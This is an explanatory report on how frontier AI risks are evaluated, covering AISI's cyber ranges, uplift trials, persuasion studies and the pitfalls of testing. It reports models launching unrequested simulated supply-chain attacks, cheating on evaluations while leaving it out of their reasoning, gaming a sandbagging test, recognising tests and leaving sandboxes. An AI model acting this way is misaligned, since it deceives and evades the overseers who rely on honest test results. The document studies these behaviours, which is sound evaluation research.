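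AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once it had access to them. The range had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI therefore could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and set out to build harder ranges.

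### Zero Energy

The hardest of these so far is Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The main difference from The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a route through the network, so it didn't know whether one existed and could not count the steps along it.

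The network has separate account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the company, so breaking into one does not automatically give access to the others. It also has automated protection on individual machines and encrypted or signed internal traffic. The agent starts without login details. It has to gain administrative control of the research systems, and proves this by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gives it this objective and no further guidance.

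AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

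Both Astra models always succeeded, so they have to be compared on time and cost instead of success rate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about unfamiliar services, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. This makes it less likely that the models were just repeating known attacks, a possibility that is hard to rule out when testers have planted the flaws themselves.

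Some of the test conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company with the same network:

- AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which are active in the public versions.
- The company had no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
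- A misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended.

The misconfiguration is the most awkward of these because AISI didn't choose it. The models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but they started with access that a real attacker would have had to gain. The result is therefore much better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can break into one. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and test both starting positions, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

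AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is reasonable as a claim about the models' abilities, because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their performance, and models that always succeed might manage something harder. But the result doesn't set a minimum for what would happen to a real company with similar protections. A competent security team might stop an intruder that spends 15 hours experimenting on its servers, and AISI didn't test whether one would.

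Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also cautioned that the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* notes that many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy. Zero Energy is also small and has no cloud services, real users or legacy systems, and it's unclear whether these differences make real networks easier or harder to attack overall.

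### What a few runs can prove

Ranges are expensive to run, so testers often have only ten or so results per model. This table gives exact 95% confidence intervals for the success rates behind AISI's results. The intervals assume that the runs are independent and each has the same chance of success.

| Range and model | Runs solved | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
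| The Last Ones: Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones: GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy: GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy: GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, the lower end of the interval is the success rate that would produce three or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate that would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. A model with success rate *p* succeeds 12 times in a row with probability *p*¹², so if all 12 of its runs succeed, the lower end is the rate at which *p*¹² = 0.025, which is 0.025^(1/12), or about 74%.

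The interval for Mythos Preview in April is wide, and the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. One success was enough to show that it could complete the attack, but the runs are much weaker evidence that the later version was better. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, they would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time by chance alone. The later version's success on Cooling Tower also suggests that it had improved.

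Failures are harder to interpret than successes, and a developer that wants to show its model is safe usually has to rely on them. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts. It would fail ten tests in a row about 60% of the time, and the developer might conclude that it lacks the ability. But an attacker who could try 50 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

More runs would narrow the intervals. To show with the same confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy at least 99% of the time, AISI would need 368 runs without a failure. At the median price, those runs would cost about $62,000, which a government institute could afford.

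But more runs on Zero Energy would not correct a flaw that affects all of them, such as the misconfiguration, or show how the model does on other networks. All 12 runs used the same network, so they are a sample of only one hardened network. AISI would probably learn more from a second network than from 300 more runs on the first, but building one could take another five months.

### Ability and propensity

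In AISI's range tests, the testers gave the model an attack to carry out, so the results show what it can do when asked but not how often it would carry out an attack unasked (its propensity).

To measure propensity, testers give a model an ordinary task in a setting where it could do something harmful, and count how often it does. In September 2026, AISI ran such a test and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software or services that other organisations rely on. The attacks were simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

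Astra's rate is more than four times Sol's, but the gap could come partly or wholly from greater skill, because a model completes an attack only if it attempts one and is able to finish it. Suppose both models had attempted attacks in 30% of runs, and Astra had finished 97% of its attempts while Sol finished 21%. Their completion rates would then be about 29% and 6%, even though they were equally inclined to attack. To separate skill from inclination, testers also have to count failed attempts.

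The rates also depend on the situations AISI chose. Most jobs that customers give Astra offer neither the opportunity nor any apparent reason to attack someone, so its rate across all jobs would be lower than 29%. The comparison between models is more informative than either percentage because both models faced the same kind of test.

How much propensity matters depends on the threat model. A low propensity to attack offers little reassurance about misuse, because the user supplies the intention and a model that never attacks unprompted may still do so on request. DualChem shows a related weakness, since the models usually answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use. If the concern is loss of control, a model that often attempts attacks but lacks the skill to finish them may do little damage now, but its developer has good reason to fix the tendency before training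 a more capable successor.

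## Testing what people can do with a model's help

A model can score highly on a question set without a beginner being able to use its help. The Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 outscored expert virologists, presents problems that are already identified and described in technical terms. A beginner has to realise that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, notice if the answer is wrong, and carry out the advice by hand. They may get stuck at any of these points, even if the model answers almost perfectly.

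### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Researchers recruit people who resemble the actor in the threat model and randomly assign them to work with or without a model. If participants could choose, the most capable might all choose the model, and the researchers would mistake the participants' skill for the model's help.

The comparison group has ordinary internet access, because a would-be attacker already has it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* likewise uses web search as the baseline for marginal risk.

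Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a harmless stand-in task that needs similar skills. They also decide in advance which outcome will count as the main result. If they tested 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the model had no effect.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

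*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people access to a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. Most of the participants were undergraduates, half of them in biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

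The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using models beforehand. Staff told the participants what to achieve but not how, and left them to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

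The main outcome was completing three tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA (cloning) and producing a harmless virus. In the model group, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The table also shows results for each task. Except for cell culture, these percentages are calculated from the ratios and differences that the researchers reported.

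| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Main outcome: cell culture, cloning and virus production | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

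Every interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. Cell culture came closest to being an exception, and the model group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the control group, a significant difference by the trial's test. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, and leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways.

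The model group also tended to get further through tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks that followed pipetting into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which uses the results of each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that access to models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. This is probably the best single summary of the trial, but it is weaker evidence than if they had planned the analysis from the start.

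### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

The main result depends on only nine people who succeeded, four in the model group and five in the other. If two more people with models had succeeded, the models would have appeared to help. The interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

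A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the sequence. In a survey, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks proved much harder than the researchers, specialists or forecasters expected, and because few participants succeeded, the trial provided little information about the difference between the groups.

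Suppose that 6% of novices succeed without a model and a model doubles this to 12%. The approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. This gives:

n = 7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) / 0.0036 ≈ 353

The trial would therefore need about 350 people in each group, or about 280 with the one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, which looks only for an improvement. Their groups had 76 and 77 people. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%.

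The study ruled out a gain as large as the 22 percentage points the researchers had planned for, because the upper end of the interval for the difference between the groups was about seven points.

The problem gets worse as the task gets harder. A trial would need about 3,900 people in each group to detect a doubling of the success rate from 0.6% to 1.2%, and novices almost always fail at the procedures whose difficulty best protects the public. Counting the intermediate steps people complete, as Hong and colleagues did, gives more information per participant. But a developer that relies on those counts has to assume that completing more steps matters even when hardly anyone finishes the task.

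### Why the models did not help more

Some of the models in the trial had beaten experts on written tests, but access to the models had only a small effect, partly because they made mistakes. In the cloning task, they often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants with models sent their first request for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

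Text may also be a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, the model group lost confidence that models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

The participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. If poor use was the main cause, the effect should grow with practice, and a skilled user could do more than the trial suggests. But participants who used models more heavily did not succeed significantly more often at cell culture, so practice alone may not be enough.

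Some parts of the set-up raise the estimate of real danger, and others lower it. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified the cloning, which spared participants obstacles that an attacker would face. They also stopped participants from studying at home or asking anyone for advice, though a determined group would do both.

### Developers' own trials

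The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with an uplift trial. Anthropic had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

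Groups this small can reveal only very large effects. If nobody in a comparison group of ten succeeded, at least five of the ten people with a model would have to succeed for the difference to be significant on a two-sided test. Grading each plan on a scale helps because it records more than success or failure, but the groups' average scores would still have to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

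Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes two further trials. In one, participants wrote a protocol for a difficult virus that scientists had already described in print. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the comparison group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. The model's own average was the highest, which suggests that the human may contribute little to written work.

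In the other trial, biology PhD graduates tried to construct catastrophic scenarios. All of their plans had critical flaws, as did the plans the model produced as an agent, whereas experts could consistently construct largely feasible plans. Anthropic used this as evidence that the model had not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for models that could replace scarce experts.

These trials are much faster than laboratory trials, and Anthropic can run them on its newest models. But they test planning, and Hong and colleagues found that doing better in the early stages of a task did not reliably lead to a finished product. No laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public. Earlier laboratory studies were short, had ten or fewer participants, or both. MCNAIR's outside review, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, encouraged Anthropic to scale up its tests with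 human participants and to work with third parties on new ones.

### Expert probing

Developers also ask specialists to question a model in open-ended sessions and judge how useful its help would be. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked experts to compare the model's scientific help with that of other sources and of experts of varying skill. They found it very good at combining published research, sometimes across several fields, and thought it might save even a specialist a lot of time. It was much weaker when a problem needed a new approach. It tended to over-engineer its experiments and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

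A trial would have had trouble producing that description, because a score of 0.4 doesn't show whether the model lacked knowledge or judgement. A specialist can follow up a strange answer, change the subject, and find a danger that nobody had written a test for. Probing also needs very few people; two experts in chemical weapons defence did the chemical part of the assessment.

With two experts, though, the results depend heavily on which two are chosen. There is also no comparison group, so the experts have to imagine how someone would manage without the model. Experts are also poor substitutes for novices because they ask precise questions and discard bad answers, which Hong and colleagues suspected their participants could not do. Expert probing is therefore likely to overstate a model's value to beginners, though it may be a fair guide to its value to a trained team. Anthropic ran its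 scenario trial partly to check the experts' findings.

### Persuasion, where the effect itself is measurable

Researchers can measure persuasion directly by asking people what they think before and after a conversation, but developers sometimes use simulated people instead. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

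Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied real people in 18,978 conversations across four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly matched each participant with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that chatted about something non-political. This table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved attitudes compared with the non-political chat, and how much further the AI persuader moved them.

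| Human persuader | Shift in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the non-political chat, and professional fundraisers raised it by less than 7 pence.

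Unlike in an uplift trial, the model here does the persuading itself, and the human persuaders represent the people a campaign could otherwise hire. The comparison still addresses how much risk the model adds, but for a campaign choosing between hiring people and using a model.

The researchers also tested why the AI did better. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Persuasive effect correlated closely with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and about as strongly for inaccurate claims as for accurate ones. Participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were giving them false information. This suggests that a developer could reduce the danger by making its model more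 accurate, since the audience won't filter out false claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered questions about their attitudes, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

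A two-point shift from a single conversation could still matter in a close vote if a campaign reached enough people. But the participants were paid volunteers, and it is much harder to get members of the public to talk politics with a stranger for 14 minutes. The experiments measure the effect of one conversation very well, but they can't show how many such conversations will take place or whether the effects of repeated ones accumulate.

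### Do the results arrive too late?

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the trial, and Mythos Preview appeared within two months of publication. Anthropic's own trials of Mythos Preview were much shorter but still took too long to run on the final version, so Anthropic used an earlier snapshot and ran automated tests to check that the two versions were comparable.

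The delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a model had clearly helped novices in 2025, it would be reasonable to assume that its more capable successors would too. A finding of little help may not hold for later models, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating theirs as a worst case.

Some of a trial's findings stay useful for longer. A trial shows how accurately written tests predict the help a model gives in practice, which could help evaluators interpret the next model's scores. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum suggests running such trials periodically to assess the overall risk, instead of running one for every release. A laboratory that kept the same tasks and recruited new participants each year could skip much of the preparation.

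However, the comparison group would need careful design. In 2025 the researchers had to block the AI summaries in search engines to keep this group from using models. A group without any AI is becoming less like the general public, but if the researchers allowed existing AI tools, they would be comparing a new model with older ones.

Meanwhile, developers have to decide on safeguards without a trial of current models. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and kept strong biological safeguards on the public version. A developer that takes this precaution can wait for laboratory evidence, but one that wanted to release a similar model without the safeguards would need that evidence first, and a trial of mid-2025 models could not provide it.

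## Why a test result can mislead

If a test makes a model look weaker than it is, the developer may release it with too few safeguards, and if it makes the model look stronger, the developer may restrict something that poses little danger. An accurate result can also mislead when the test conditions differ from the ones people care about. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what the researchers actually measured and which claims that measurement supports, as her graduate-school journal club did for every paper.

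### Too little elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, further training or more computing power. When a model fails a test after weak elicitation, the testers learn little about what a more determined user could get from it.

Evaluators usually cap the tokens, steps, time or money an agent can spend on each attempt. Until late 2025 the cap rarely mattered, because most models got stuck early and gained nothing from continuing. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports what happened when AISI and Irregular each ran their own private cyber tasks with much larger budgets. Recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the usual budget. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

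AISI found that the success rate *S* rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget *B*:

S = a + b log₂ B

Each doubling of the token budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, *b*. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or 4.64 doublings, so *b* is about 5.4 points. Raising the rate from 30% to 40% would then take about 180 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 2 million would badly underestimate this model, but each extra point would need more additional tokens than the last.

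A cap also distorts results unevenly, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon on narrow cyber tasks from about two hours to 14.

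Newer models gain more from a larger token budget than older ones, so the budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An apparent doubling every five months at the smaller budget would be a doubling about every three months at the larger one.

The effect varies a lot between tests. This table shows the average gains reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* when AISI's researchers used larger budgets than published evaluations typically do.

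| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath: advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench: software tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench: medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

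The software tests already had large computing budgets, which explains some of the difference, but HealthBench scores barely rose with extra computing even though that test's budget had been tiny. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeated answers added 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, and nine points when they weren't. Such feedback is realistic for an intruder, who finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, but less so for a novice growing cells, who may wait days to discover a mistake.

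MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. AISI is trying to identify that point for its own tests. It now runs models at several token budgets and reports how performance changes between them, so that readers can distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. It is also developing ways to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

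A single attempt costs little. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 cyber tasks in AISI's set would cost about $3,600 per model.

Irregular proposes choosing the budget for each attempt by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose that attempts succeed 1% of the time at $2 each, 20% at $10 and 25% at $50. The cost per success is then $200, $50 and $200 respectively. The $10 budget is the best guide to what an attacker would pay, but it misses some of the model's ability. A tester who wants to rule out a catastrophic attack by a rich state should therefore also test above the budget with the lowest cost per success.

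### Leaked questions

Contamination means that test questions or their answers have got into a model's training data. Suppose a model would answer a share *p* of the questions correctly without having seen them, that a share *c* has leaked, and that the model remembers every leaked answer. Its score is:

s = c + (1 − c)p

If a model would answer 50% of unseen questions correctly, but a fifth of the test's questions have leaked and it gets all of those right, it scores 60%. A tester who keeps back an equally difficult set of questions can use the score on that set to estimate *p*, the model's score without leaks. The share of questions that leaked, *c*, is then (*s* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *s* is the score on the original test. The Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing some questions and hiding the rest, which also lets outside experts judge the quality of the published ones.

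Contamination exaggerates the danger on a capability test, but it can hide the danger on a test of whether a model behaves safely. The model may give the approved answer to a question it has seen before and a harmful answer to a new one. According to Business Standard, Anthropic recommends fresh and varied test data for this reason.

### Cheating

A model with tools can also reach the right answer by breaking the rules of the test. In tests by METR (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited faults in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden material that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways, but Sol broke the rules so often that none of the estimates was reliable.

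| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating attempts as failures underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

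METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models at software and research, and that it had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores from OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on figures from the developer whose model METR was assessing.

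In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined for cheating had attempted it unprompted. AISI counted any action that went outside the task's scope or broke its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, such as searching the internet for a solution or attacking a system that was not the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates.

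| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. If the runs are independent, each rate has a margin of error of two or three percentage points. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. METR had detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it tested with the same set-up, but Sol's rate in AISI's tests was unremarkable. Cheating rates evidently depend on the test as well as the model, and METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect them.

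AISI's percentages are lower bounds on cheating attempts, because the automated monitor that found the attempts may have missed some. Staff review the transcripts by hand before publication, and AISI knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported, so its published capability scores aren't necessarily inflated by the same amount.

Asking the models was much less effective, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also a poor guide. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and Sol's reasoning gave no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of cases.

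Cheating is sometimes itself evidence of a dangerous ability. A model that copies a published solution shows that it can search the web, but one that breaks into the computer running the test shows real hacking skill. Evaluators should include that skill in a threat assessment, even though the break-in should not count towards the model's score.

### Recognising a test

A model may also work out that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Anthropic describes this as a growing problem for tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends), because a model may be more cautious in a test than in real use. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a closed test environment had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator, although staff had tried to hide clues to both.

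The corresponding worry for capability tests is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Sandbagging weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and their test would reveal the ability 90% of the time if the model had it. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability falls to about 9%. But if a model with the ability would also hide it 30% of the time, the test would reveal it only 63% of the time, and a failure would leave a 27% chance that the model had it. A success would be just as convincing, since a model can't fake an ability it lacks unless it cheats or has seen the answers.

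There are few good measurements of how often this happens. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game a sandbagging test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, but failed to work out the test's purpose. In about 70% of these samples it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring, so its strategies didn't work. This is somewhat reassuring about Sol, but may not apply to a model that guesses better. Evaluators often look for test recognition in a model's written reasoning, which can leave it out just as it left out cheating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

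A propensity test can overstate or understate how likely a model is to misbehave in real use. A model might break a rule in a test because it has concluded that the situation is artificial and nobody will get hurt. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about how testers would assess them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this somewhat surprising. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models even though their rates didn't match those in real use.

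A clean result from a future model could be hard to interpret. Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassured METR, because it showed that OpenAI could detect misbehaviour and was willing to report it. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that the models had learned to hide them. It thinks outsiders can't settle this with an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

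### Differences between a test and real use

Testers often make a test unrealistic on purpose. In its cyber range tests, AISI has switched off developers' classifiers and given models internet access to find out what a capable attacker could do. Those conditions suit that question, but the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. The table lists some common differences between tests and real use, and the conclusions each one affects.

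| Difference from real use | Conclusion it weakens | Conclusion it affects much less |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are off | How dangerous the public version is | What someone with stolen weights could do |
| Nobody defends the network | Whether an attack on a real company would succeed | Whether the model can find and exploit flaws |
| The setting looks artificial | How often the model misbehaves | Whether it can complete a task, if it tries |
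| The instructions omit rules that customers would state | How often the model breaks rules at work | Whether it could break them |
| The test consists of single messages | Whether long conversations stay safe | Whether the model knows a dangerous fact |

Instructions can greatly change a model's measured propensity to misbehave. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes Siren, a test in which Anthropic gave agents routine work inside deliberately weak sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them) and left something useful outside. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked or went outside 21–32% of the time. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. The lower figure is the right one for a company that always states the rules. But customers will sometimes forget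 to state them, and the higher figure better indicates what could happen then.

Attackers have internet access, so a test without it may underestimate them. But internet access also lets a model look up answers and reach outside systems during a test. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that used the internet after incidents in its own testing. The pause made its testing safer but less like a real attack.

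OpenAI tries to make its behaviour tests more realistic by having different models continue real conversations from which identifying details have been removed. In tests of agents, another model simulates the tools' responses. Inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal that the setting is artificial, and a more capable model is more likely to notice them.

### Single messages and whole conversations

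Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) criticises the common practices of testing a model's safety with single messages and counting how often it refuses. People often get harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that responds safely to the first message may still fail by the fifth. Business Standard recounts Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative looking for a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user wants to target vulnerable people.

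AISI's earlier work on fraud supports this concern. Models gave more help when a request came as a series of harmless-looking questions than when its purpose was explicit. But AISI also found that the models of the time gave minimal practical help with complex crimes, so failing to recognise someone's purpose does not always add much risk.

Anthropic recommends using one model to play the user. Unlike a fixed list of questions, this model can respond to what the tested model says. The tested model fails a conversation if any of its replies is inappropriate. This is a sensible standard for a conversation, but the results are not comparable with scores on single messages. A model with a constant 1% chance of failing on each reply would fail 14% of 15-reply conversations, even though its behaviour did not worsen over the conversation.

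Testers have to record results turn by turn to find out whether behaviour deteriorates during a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) does this and continues after the first unsafe response. It found that safety declined, and that increasingly unsafe or effective prompts did not seem to be the cause. Longer conversations can also improve a model's behaviour. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites work in which models became more likely to acknowledge suicide risk after the user had disclosed it several times.

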